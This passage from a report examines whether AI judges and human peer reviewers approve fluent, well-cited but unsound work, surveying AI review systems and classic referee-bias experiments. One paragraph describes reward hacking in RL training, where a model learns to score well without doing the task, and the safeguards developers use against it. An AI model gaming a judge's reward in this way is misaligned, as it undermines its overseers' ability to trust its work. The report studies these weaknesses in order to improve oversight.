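# Can AI overseers reject fluent, well-cited work whose conclusion is wrong?

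## What the overseer is asked to do

An AI judge is a language model that assesses work by a person or another model. It may score a single answer, pick the better of two, or recommend accepting or rejecting a paper. The judge is an overseer when its verdict decides whether the work is accepted, rewarded or relied on, much like a teacher marking an exam or a referee reviewing for a journal. People have long worried that human overseers may approve confident, well-written work with many references even though its conclusion is wrong. The same worry applies to AI judges, and it matters more now because they assess far more work than they did a few years ago.

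### What goes in and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a general definition of a judge as a system that takes one or more pieces of work and an evaluation context (the instructions and criteria) and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. In practice, the context is mostly a prompt. One typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to reason step by step and then rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Another has it choose the better of two responses to the same question. A judge may also get a reference answer to compare against, which helps with factual questions where its own knowledge is unreliable.

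Under the 1-to-10 prompt, the judge gives one score for both accuracy and clarity. A judge that follows the prompt faithfully will score a clear wrong answer above a muddled wrong one, and possibly above a muddled right one. A better judge would not fix this, because the fault would be in the instructions.

AI judges have three main uses, and grading is the simplest. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies a task in which a judge reads one student's solution alongside a reference answer and awards marks under a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The judge has to notice missing steps and decide on partial credit, but it is given the right answer.

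An AI reviewer judges a whole paper, and its instructions can be very short or very long. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with a 978-line prompt. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system takes a paper as a PDF and assesses its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. The model can run Python code when it checks evaluations and correctness, and can search the web when it weighs significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. The submitting authors receive a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references, but no score or recommendation.

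Many AI reviewers list problems without giving a verdict, and a human decides whether to reject the work. For example, OpenAIReview, an open-source tool tested in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), returns some overall feedback and a list of comments, each tied to a quoted passage. A reviewer like this can find a fatal flaw and still bury it in a long list. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) split reviews into separate concerns and counted a median of 36 in a review by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 11 in a human one.

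Writing a good review is different from correctly rejecting a paper. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid human experts on 124 social science and other scholarly manuscripts. Blind judges, both AI models and former journal editors, preferred the AI reviews, which also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is strong evidence that AI reviews are now useful to authors. But the reviewers' instructions were to help the author revise and not to dwell on whether the paper met a particular standard, so the study doesn't show how often either kind of reviewer would have rejected an unsound paper.

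AI review is already routine in computer science. The AAAI-26 system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 a paper. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, and humans still make every decision. At ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 91.5% of surveyed reviewers who were allowed limited use of a model reported using one, as did 22.5% of those who were completely banned from doing so. Authors use the tools too, and ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, offered its authors private feedback from a Google system that three other conferences had already used.

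The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward; *Judging the Judges* (2026) mentions calculators and compilers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that most real-world tasks have no such check. For those tasks, developers have an AI judge score each attempt against a rubric.

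*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one such reward. The model under training predicts what an AI agent will observe after it acts. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the average multiplied by five, so it runs from 5 to 25. For part of the data, a program also checks correctness and awards either 0 or 25. The developers describe this check as an anchor against reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. They also remove the model's reasoning before the judge reads the prediction, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot raise the score. Mistakes that the judge makes consistently during training can become habits of the trained model.

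### Three ways for a conclusion to be wrong

In an invented example, a school district pays for a tutoring programme and commissions a report on it. The report is fluent and well laid out, and it concludes that the programme raised test scores. Its results table gives an average gain of 2 points, with a 95% interval from -1 to 5. For support, the report cites a review of earlier tutoring programmes, but that review found no effect.

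A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in about 95% of repeated studies. This one stretches from a small loss to a moderate gain and includes zero. If the programme did nothing at all, a difference of 2 points or more, in one direction or the other, would still turn up in roughly one such study in five. So the table does not establish that tutoring raised scores. (It does not establish that tutoring failed, either. A true gain of 4 points would fit the data perfectly well.)

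Work is unsound when its own results, its cited sources or the facts fail to support its conclusion. Neither the tutoring report's results nor its cited sources support its conclusion, and nobody knows yet whether the facts do. Each kind of failure requires quite different work from the overseer.

The overseer can see that the conclusion does not follow from the results just by reading carefully, because everything it needs is in the table. Several of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in real papers can be caught this way, such as an abstract that contradicts the body or percentages that sum to more than 100. Some also require a calculation, so a code interpreter helps. Long papers are harder to check, since a claim on the first page may depend on a table many pages later. OpenAIReview therefore keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, and checks each new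 passage against it.

But the overseer cannot catch the misreported review by rereading the report. A sentence attributing a finding to a source looks the same whether or not the source contains the finding, so the overseer has to open the source. Zubeldia and colleagues grade such errors by severity, from a slightly misquoted value, through a method credited to a paper that did not use it, to a cited conclusion turned into its opposite. The tutoring report's error is near the top of that scale. Yet *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes that existing AI judges often evaluate a response by reading only the response. Such a judge can catch a misreported source only if it learned enough about that source in training, which is more likely for a well-known paper than for an obscure one.

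Finally, a conclusion can be false even when the report is consistent and its citations are accurate. Suppose the table had shown a gain of 5 points with an interval from 2 to 8, and the cited review had agreed. The conclusion could still be false if, for example, the tutors had drilled pupils on the actual test questions and the report's authors never found out. Noticing this takes outside knowledge or a new trial. Graders can get that knowledge from a reference answer, but in research nobody has one, so an overseer with only the paper to go on may have no way to tell. Passing this version of the report would be a mistake in some sense, but it would hardly be a sign of careless reviewing, as passing the original would be.

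### Why polish used to be a fair clue

Polish covers fluent prose, tidy formatting, a confident tone, and the mere presence of citations, which make work look good without bearing on whether it is right. The findings of a cited source do bear on whether the conclusion is right, so they are not polish.

Human readers had decent reasons to pay attention to polish. Writing well takes time and some command of the subject, and authors who are careful with their sentences are often careful with their data. As an example with invented numbers, if half of all reports are sound, and 80% of the sound ones but only 30% of the unsound ones are polished, then the chance that a polished report is sound is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. If a model polishes every report, that chance falls back to 50%.

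Something like this seems to have happened to scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, using word patterns in the abstracts to identify those a model had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without a model, but a worse chance among model-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

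The reversal goes further than the calculation above, in which polish only stops being informative. One possible reason is that authors with weaker results rely more on the model. The study cannot settle this because it is observational, its detector is imperfect, and publication is only a rough proxy for quality. The models were also much weaker than today's. The evidence that polish no longer indicates quality is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of the reversal. The cause of this loss is simple. As *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes, AI agents produce fluent, properly formatted text by default, even when the study behind it is thin.

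There is some evidence that human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate wording while one AI rater did not. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, took 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 and estimated how much reviewers rewarded long, non-technical words in the abstract. Early on, an abstract one standard deviation richer in such words went with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end the figure was -0.015, which is practically nothing. Zheng compared these with machine reviews of papers from the same years, all generated in early 2025 by one model family with one prompt. The machine's figure hardly moved, from 0.080 to 0.082. Because this rater was fixed, the comparison suggests that the change came from the human reviewers and not only from the papers, assuming that changes in the mix of papers would have pushed both sets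 of scores the same way. It also suggests that a judge tuned to match past human preferences may keep rewarding a feature of the writing after people have stopped.

### Good presentation and welcome conclusions

An overseer who accepts the tutoring report may be responding to its presentation, or may simply like its conclusion. Most people would be glad to hear that tutoring works, and many already think it does. A conclusion is congenial if it agrees with what the reviewer believes or hopes, and it may then get less scrutiny even in a badly written report. The term applies more loosely to a language model, where it means a conclusion that the model's training makes it expect or that the prompt suggests the user would like.

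The accepted report alone cannot show which of these happened. Two edits can. Rewrite the report in clumsy, badly formatted prose, keeping the table, the claim and the citation. If the overseer now rejects it, the presentation made the difference. Or keep the prose and turn the result around, so that the table shows a loss of 2 points with an interval from -5 to 1 and the report concludes that tutoring lowered scores. The evidence is exactly as weak as before, and the cited review still found no effect. An overseer who objects to the interval only in this version was going easy on the welcome one. (The psychologist Michael Mahoney tried a reversal of this kind on journal referees in the 1970s.)

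Much of the research on AI judges concerns presentation. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), for example, covers 99,277 journal articles from a national assessment of British research. In many fields, the length and linguistic complexity of an abstract correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's quality scores than with the experts' scores. The study did not test cause and effect. It also does not show whether ChatGPT favours conclusions it expects, since a judge could have either weakness without the other.

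High scores alone are weak evidence that polish or congenial findings influenced a model's scores, because a model that scores everything generously would give high scores too. Fichtl and colleagues had three models score 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, to which human reviewers had given an average of 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, averaged 7.9. GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as the humans had (a correlation of 0.62), so a higher pass mark might correct much of its generosity. A higher pass mark would do little for Llama and Qwen, whose scores did not correlate significantly with the human ones.

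## How human referees treat congenial results and impressive presentation

Researchers have tried both kinds of edit on human referees, randomly assigning each referee one version of a manuscript. Two versions that differ only in the feature being tested form a matched pair. If one version gets more favorable reviews, the cause is either the edit or chance. Most of these experiments changed the manuscript's reported result, and the best known is nearly fifty years old.

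### Mahoney's experiment on behaviourists

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether rewards backfire. One group argued that a child who wins prizes for doing puzzles will lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists, whose classroom methods relied on rewards, almost all denied this. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) used this dispute to test whether referees apply the same standards to results they like and results they dislike.

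He invented a study of three groups of preschool children. For four weeks, one group won toys for solving more puzzles, a second had the same puzzles but no prizes, and a third had no puzzles. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles again, without prizes. The key result was how keen the rewarded children still were to play with them.

Mahoney wrote this up in five versions with identical introductions, methods and reference lists. One had results that favoured rewards. Another had the same graph with the rewarded and unrewarded puzzle-players swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm. Neither had a discussion. A third stopped after the methods. The last two reported ambiguous data and included a discussion, in which Mahoney interpreted the data as favouring rewards in one version and as counting against them in the other.

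He sent these to 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which campaigned for behaviourist psychology. He assigned the versions at random, told the referees that any missing sections were still in preparation, and got 67 reviews back. The ratings below run from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept. The last column concerns an accidental inconsistency in the manuscript.

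| Version | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Referees who pointed out the inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Uncongenial results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, congenial discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, uncongenial discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

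The referees rated the method higher when it produced results they liked. The same methods section scored 4.2 with congenial results and 2.4 with uncongenial ones. The average recommendation fell from 3.2, between major and minor revisions, to 1.8, a little below major revisions. Both differences were statistically significant, but only narrowly. All five groups found the topic about equally relevant, so lack of interest in the question doesn't explain the gap. One referee called the congenial version "an excellent paper", while a referee of the uncongenial version saw so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

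Referees rated manuscripts with ambiguous data lowest, even when the discussion supported their own view that rewards did no harm. This counts in their favour, because they judged the manuscripts by the inconclusive graph rather than the agreeable text. They were lenient when the data supported their view, but came nowhere near accepting manuscripts whose agreeable conclusion the data did not support.

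The version without results did about as well as the congenial one. Uncongenial results may have hurt the paper more than congenial results helped it, although the groups are too small to be sure. Mahoney suggested letting referees judge the question and method without seeing the results. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) took up this idea in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, for a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology*.

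In Mahoney's study, scoring the method separately did not protect that judgement from referees' feelings about the findings. Among referees who saw clear results, the method rating and the final recommendation were almost perfectly correlated (0.94). Mahoney could not tell which influenced the other, but he suspected a halo effect, in which one overall impression affects every part of the assessment.

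### The inconsistency that most sympathetic referees left out

A typing error in Mahoney's manuscripts produced the finding most directly relevant to oversight. The methods section described randomly dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed twelve children. Mahoney had not noticed the error before he sent the manuscripts to referees. Of the referees who saw congenial results, 25% pointed it out, compared with 71.4% of those who saw uncongenial results.

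The contrast is memorable but fragile. The percentages and the number of reviews imply that 3 of 12 referees mentioned the problem in the congenial version and 10 of 14 in the uncongenial one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.047. If one more referee of the congenial version had mentioned the problem, the p-value would have been about 0.11. Mahoney also had not planned to measure this, and an outcome chosen afterwards deserves more caution than one chosen in advance.

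The mixed-results groups also showed the opposite pattern, with 53.8% of referees mentioning the inconsistency when the discussion was congenial and 28.6% when it was uncongenial. These groups are just as small, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the idea that referees relax whenever a paper takes their side doesn't fit the results in all five groups.

Mahoney counted the referees who mentioned the problem, and others may have noticed it without saying so. It was a typing error, and a referee who admired the paper could reasonably have taken it for one. A referee who wanted to reject the paper had more reason to mention it. Whether a referee missed the problem or left it out makes little difference to an editor who relies on the reviews, because the editor won't learn of it either way. But the remedy differs, because a referee who overlooks errors needs to read more carefully,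 while one who leaves them out needs to be asked for a full list.

The study has other limits. All the referees came from one journal in one field, and Mahoney inferred their views from their connection with it instead of asking them. At least one may not have had the expected preference, because a referee of the version without results wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse. The referees also disagreed a great deal with one another. They expected their method ratings to agree at about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, but the actual figure was 0.03. When individual ratings vary this much, the average of a dozen can shift a good deal by luck.

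### Positive findings in medicine, psychology and economics

A much larger trial by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010) later tested the same idea at two orthopaedic journals, using deliberately planted errors. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) summarises it in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*. The researchers fabricated two versions of a report of a well-designed randomised trial, one reporting a difference on the main outcome and the other reporting none. They sent one version to each of 238 reviewers and received 210 reviews.

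Of the referees who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the version that found no difference. Referees gave the methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, though the two sections were identical. Referees of the positive version reported an average of 0.41 planted errors, compared with 0.85 for the other version. The researchers found the same pattern that Mahoney had found by accident, but they had set out to measure it, and they had about eight times as many referees as his two main groups combined.

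Closer reading of the no-difference version seems a more natural explanation for at least part of the gap than the alternative, that both groups saw equally many errors and referees listed them only when they wanted grounds for rejection. The alternative is possible, but 80% of the referees of the no-difference version recommended publishing it. If those referees had reported errors at the same rate as readers of the positive version, the other 20% would have had to report about 2.6 errors each, more than six times that rate, to bring the average up to 0.85.

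A positive finding is not always a congenial one. In Mahoney's experiment both versions found an effect, and which one referees welcomed depended on their own theory. In the orthopaedic trial only one version found an effect, and the researchers did not ask the surgeons what they expected. The referees may have believed in the treatment, or they may simply have found the lack of a clear effect dull. Dullness would be a decent reason to rank a paper lower, but it would not justify marking down its methods or reporting half as many errors in the positive version.

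Psychologists found a smaller effect in a field experiment at a 2015 conference. Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz, who organised the conference, ran the experiment on their own reviewers and published it as *Metascience on Peer Review*. They slipped an invented abstract in among the real submissions, according to *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* by Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger who gave the keynote at the conference. Each of the 127 reviewers saw a version of the abstract that reported either a statistically significant or a non-significant result and presented the study as either original work or a replication.

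The version with significant results scored roughly one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039). Originality made no difference. The organisers called the score difference some evidence of a small bias and thought the bias unlikely to have changed many acceptances.

The true effect in ordinary reviewing could be larger or smaller than the one measured. The abstracts were at most 300 words long, so reviewers had little to judge besides the result, which could have inflated its influence. But the division that held the conference was unusually committed to open science, and its members may have taken more care than most to be fair to null results. The experiment also did not measure missed errors, since the organisers did not plant any.

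In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) asked experts in economics to evaluate descriptions of studies that differed only in whether they had found an effect. The experts considered null results less publishable, less important and lower in quality, even when the sample size was the same. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, so editorial experience did not seem to remove the penalty.

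The experts also believed that the null results were less precisely estimated, although the precision was the same. That belief was a factual error, whereas finding a null result less interesting is partly a matter of taste. The penalty was larger when experts predicted a large effect, which suggests that expectations matter as well as a general dislike of null results.

Not every study finds a bias. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared how often a journal published real medical manuscripts with positive and negative results. After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, positive results had an estimated 1.30 times the odds of publication (95% interval 0.87 to 1.96). The difference was not statistically significant, and the interval ranges from a slight preference for negative results to nearly double the odds for positive ones, so the study is weak evidence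 against the experiments. Researchers may also submit only their strongest null results if they expect journals to favor positive ones, and adjusting for measured quality may not fully correct for this.

The broader evidence on peer review is fairly favourable to referees. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments in working peer-review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. He found that changes to the process often altered what reviewers did but had little effect on their core judgements. He also found that peer review was better at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking good ones, and he rejected the view that it is highly ineffective. But he notes that these experiments do not observe the true quality of the work, so a stable judgement in them need not be correct. A referee could be very good at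 rejecting obviously poor papers and still be lenient with a plausible one that has a welcome result.

### When the referee has a side

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993), a study about extrasensory perception (ESP), comes closest to putting two opposed camps through the same test. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, using their organisations' mailing lists. According to a blogger's account of the paper, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74) and 30% of the sceptics (about 39) responded.

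Each of them evaluated an invented ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" in mild sensory isolation tries to pick up an image that a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. Koehler varied whether the result supported ESP. He also varied the quality of the work through details such as how the experimenters randomised the images, how they separated the two people and whether the judges knew the right answer. Some parapsychologists received a version with no results at all.

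Both camps gave better ratings to experiments that agreed with them, so people who disagreed about ESP used the same result as a reason to trust a study or to distrust it. The sceptics seemed to favour agreeable results somewhat more, but the difference between the camps was only marginal (p below 0.10). Few people replied, and those who cared most may have been the most likely to, so this comparison is weak evidence, though the tendency both camps shared is more secure.

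The written comments showed a less clear pattern. Most were negative, and the high-quality experiment did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the low-quality one. Sceptics criticised the better experiment less than the worse one, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. This is odd, given how strongly the result affected the sceptics' numerical ratings. The blogger suggests that some sceptics gave a low score and then found little to say in support of it. If so, referees' scores and written reasons do not always match, and an editor who reads only one of them will miss the mismatch.

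*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* describes a later experiment that used the same controversial field. 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two nearly identical abstracts, one presenting the findings as parapsychology and the other as neuroscience. Readers rated the neuroscience findings as stronger, more valid and more reliable. Among readers of the parapsychology abstract, ratings also correlated with a questionnaire measure of belief in such phenomena. The preference for neuroscience could be justified if parapsychology has earned less trust over the years. The correlation with personal belief is harder to defend, because the field's record is the same for every reader.

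The effect also occurs with topics less divisive than ESP. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's findings and then gave them a report of the study. Those who had predicted correctly rated its methodology more highly and considered its findings more important, more interesting and more obvious.

*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) examined reviews at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only scientific validity. Reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were close to them in the co-authorship network. Scores fell by about as much between co-authors and reviewers two steps away (a co-author's co-author) as between those reviewers and ones three or more steps away. Friendship doesn't account for the whole pattern, since few people do favours for a co-author's co-author.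 The researchers think it more likely that scientists close to each other in the network share a school of thought, and that reviewers favour work from their own school even when they mean to be fair. However, the data are observational, and reviewers may also better understand the work of authors close to them.

People may be most lenient when they assess a verdict on their own work. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), authors rated the quality of the reviews their own papers had received. Reviews recommending acceptance scored on average 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending rejection. When the researchers compared matched reviews, authors also credited the favourable ones with better understanding, wider coverage and better-substantiated claims. Authors had nothing to gain by rating favourable reviews higher, since the ratings did not affect the reviewers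 or the decisions on the papers.

### References, equations and famous names

Far fewer experiments have changed a manuscript's presentation while leaving its evidence alone. *Getting published* (Mahoney, Kazdin and Kenigsberg, 1978) tested the effect of references. According to *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993), the researchers sent one article to 68 volunteer referees for two behaviourist journals. In half the copies, the fictitious author supported the argument by citing his or her own papers "in press", meaning accepted but not yet published. The other half had no such references.

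Referees considered the version with self-citations more innovative and more publishable, and both differences were statistically significant. A referee could infer from a citation to a forthcoming paper that another journal had accepted the author's work, but that is information about the author. The forthcoming papers could bear on the argument only through their contents, and they did not exist. Even if they had, a referee in 1978 could hardly have looked up a paper that was still in press. The references therefore raised the ratings just by being present, which makes them polish in the strict sense.

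In the same experiment, half the copies in each group placed the author at a prestigious institution and half at a little-known college. The author's institution made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that behaviourists may not have found even the prestigious institutions especially impressive, because none of the institutions was known for behaviourist psychology.

Later work on prestige is mixed. *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, in The Scientist, reports a trial in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal read the same invented manuscript. Half were told that it was by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the findings suggested that hiding such names could reduce bias. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports a much larger experiment, with its plan registered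 in advance, in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts from more and less prestigious countries and universities. It found weak evidence that this status biased the ratings. Prestige may sway reviewers more when a paper is by past presidents of their own professional body than when an abstract names a good university.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested a change that should have lowered people's opinion of a text. He recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small jobs. All reported a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

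One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On average, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher. This difference is modest, given that individual readers' preferences for one abstract over the other had a standard deviation of 21 points. But the effect varied greatly with readers' training. Those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Those from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those from other fields, such as education, 13.9 points higher. The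 16 readers with medical degrees were too few to say much about.

General research experience did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowing the relevant subject might help. Eriksson mentions an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Eriksson notes that he did not test the mechanism, and that people with technical degrees may differ from the others in some way besides their knowledge of mathematics.

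This evidence is limited. The participants earned $0.50 for about five minutes' work, only 12% of them had a doctorate, and nobody would act on their ratings. Both abstracts also described serious published research, so nobody accepted a false conclusion because of the equation. The experiment on self-citations has the same limitation. Both experiments show that people give credit for features they haven't understood or checked, which is only part of approving polished but unsound work. To test whether polish leads referees to approve such work, a researcher would have to add it to a paper whose conclusion is wrong and see whether they accept the paper.

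### Is it rational to distrust a surprising result?

Referees can defend treating congenial and uncongenial results differently. If someone reports that a familiar drug has suddenly stopped working, it is sensible to suspect that the bottles were mixed up, which nobody would suspect if the drug worked as usual. *Polarization and disagreement*, an article on a blog of the Center for Advanced Studies in Munich (CAS LMU), makes the general point that background beliefs should influence how people take up evidence. Bias begins when those beliefs have too much influence.

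Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, lets us calculate how much a referee can reasonably favour congenial results. Suppose that one study in five is flawed and that the referee's favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that sound studies are right 95% of the time, while flawed studies are equally likely to support or contradict the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

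Of 1,000 studies of hypotheses like this one, 800 would be sound and 200 flawed. Among the sound studies, 720 would test a true hypothesis, producing 684 congenial results and 36 contrary ones. The other 80 would test a false hypothesis, producing 4 congenial results and 76 contrary ones. The sound studies would therefore produce 688 congenial and 112 contrary results in total, and the flawed studies would add 100 of each.

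A contrary result therefore comes from a flawed study in 100 of 212 cases (47%), compared with 100 of 788 (13%) for a congenial result. A referee who knows only the direction of the result can already infer that a contrary study is more than three times as likely to be flawed as a congenial one.

This justifies checking contrary results more closely. A referee with one afternoon for two papers should spend more of it on the surprising one. It may even justify a lower rating for an identical methods section, if the referee takes the rating to cover both how well the authors described the study and how well they carried it out. Sloppy execution doesn't always show in the description, but an unexpected result is a hint of it.

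The referee's prior belief does not justify ignoring the contrary result. The hypothesis is true for 126 of the 212 contrary results (36 from sound studies and 90 from flawed ones), so the referee's confidence should fall from 90% to 59%. A referee who dismisses the study because it is probably flawed, and remains 90% confident, has given the prior belief too much weight.

The defence also needs the prior belief to be well founded. With a prior of 0.6, the chance of a flaw is 23% after a contrary result and 17% after a congenial one, and with a prior of 0.5 it is 20% either way. The effect of rewards on children's interest was still disputed when Mahoney ran his experiment, so a behaviourist who was 90% sure may have been overconfident. If a sceptic and a parapsychologist are each 90% confident in their view of ESP, then whichever of them agrees with a study's result will put the chance of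 a flaw at 13%, and the other will put it at 47%. Both are reasoning consistently, so the editor's choice between them as referee largely determines the verdict.

The assumption that a flawed study's result is a coin flip matters even more than the prior. Authors who get an unwelcome result often look for a mistake, while those who get a welcome one may stop looking, so the flawed studies that reach a referee could give congenial results more often than a coin flip would. In the example, sound studies give a congenial result 86% of the time. If flawed studies did too, the direction of the result would carry no information about flaws. If flawed studies did so 95% of the time, a congenial result would have a 22% chance of coming from a flawed study and a contrary one only 8%, so the referee should be more suspicious of congenial results. Nobody knows the real figure in most fields, so a referee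 can't assume that the calculation favours distrusting surprising results.

When referees' verdicts decide what other people see, rejecting every contrary result because of the 47% leaves readers with 788 congenial studies and no contrary ones. Readers would also see only congenial studies if every hypothesis were false, so they learn from the published record only what the referees already believed. A referee who instead passes a contrary study with a warning about its likely flaws lets readers decide for themselves how much to doubt it.

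The defence also doesn't excuse missing a contradiction printed in the paper. Eight children can't be divided into threes, whether or not prizes affect their interest in puzzles. The probabilities of 47% and 13% are starting points for a referee who has not yet read the paper closely. They can guide decisions about slow checks, such as asking for the raw data or rerunning an analysis. Comparing the number of children in the methods section with the number in the table takes a minute or so, so it is worth doing even at 13%, or about one study in eight.

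The congenial and contrary piles each contain 100 flawed studies, so a referee who reads only the contrary studies carefully will let half of the flawed ones through. The flawed congenial studies are harder to find because they are among 788 papers rather than 212. That is a reason to use quick checks on the congenial papers, but not to skip them.

Once a referee has seen a contradiction, it should count against a congenial paper too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of flawed studies contain a visible contradiction and 5% of sound ones do, through harmless slips like Mahoney's. Among the congenial studies, 30 flawed and about 34 sound papers would then contain a contradiction, so a congenial paper with one has a 47% chance of being flawed. That makes it as suspect as a contrary result nobody has read yet, and it should be checked just as closely. The orthopaedic referees who read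 the positive version reported fewer than half as many planted errors, so they missed much of the evidence that should have changed their minds. The defence doesn't cover the economists studied by Chopra and colleagues either. A surprising null result may be a reason to suspect a mistake, but it is no reason to consider an equally precise estimate less precise.

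## How many planted errors human reviewers find

Human referees miss most of the errors in a bad paper even when they have no particular reason to like its result. Since the 1990s, medical journals have measured this by adding known errors to a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reports. Reviewers typically report a quarter to a third of the serious errors. They reject these papers much more often than one would expect from such low counts, so any comparison with AI reviewers should include both the rejection rate and the share of errors found.

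### A conclusion that the results did not support

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented manuscript containing ten major errors and thirteen minor ones. The manuscript described a placebo-controlled trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine. The researchers received 203 reviews, 199 of which made a recommendation.

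| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% |

The 199 reviewers found an average of about 34% of the major errors. Those who found more errors were more likely to reject the paper, but even the reviewers who rejected it reported well under half of its errors.

The most worrying result is that 68% of the reviewers missed that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. At most about 65 reviewers noticed this, but 117 recommended rejection, so at least 50 or so rejected the paper for other reasons. They reached the right verdict, but an editor reading their reports would not have learned that the conclusion was unsupported. If the authors had fixed the faults these reviewers listed, they might have accepted the paper with its conclusion unchanged.

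### Hiding the authors' names and signing the review

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested two popular ideas for making reviewers more careful at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, in *Effect on quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*. Hiding the authors' names might stop reviewers from trusting a paper because of who wrote it, and having to sign their reports might make them work harder. The researchers introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted, sent it to 420 reviewers, and received 221 reports.

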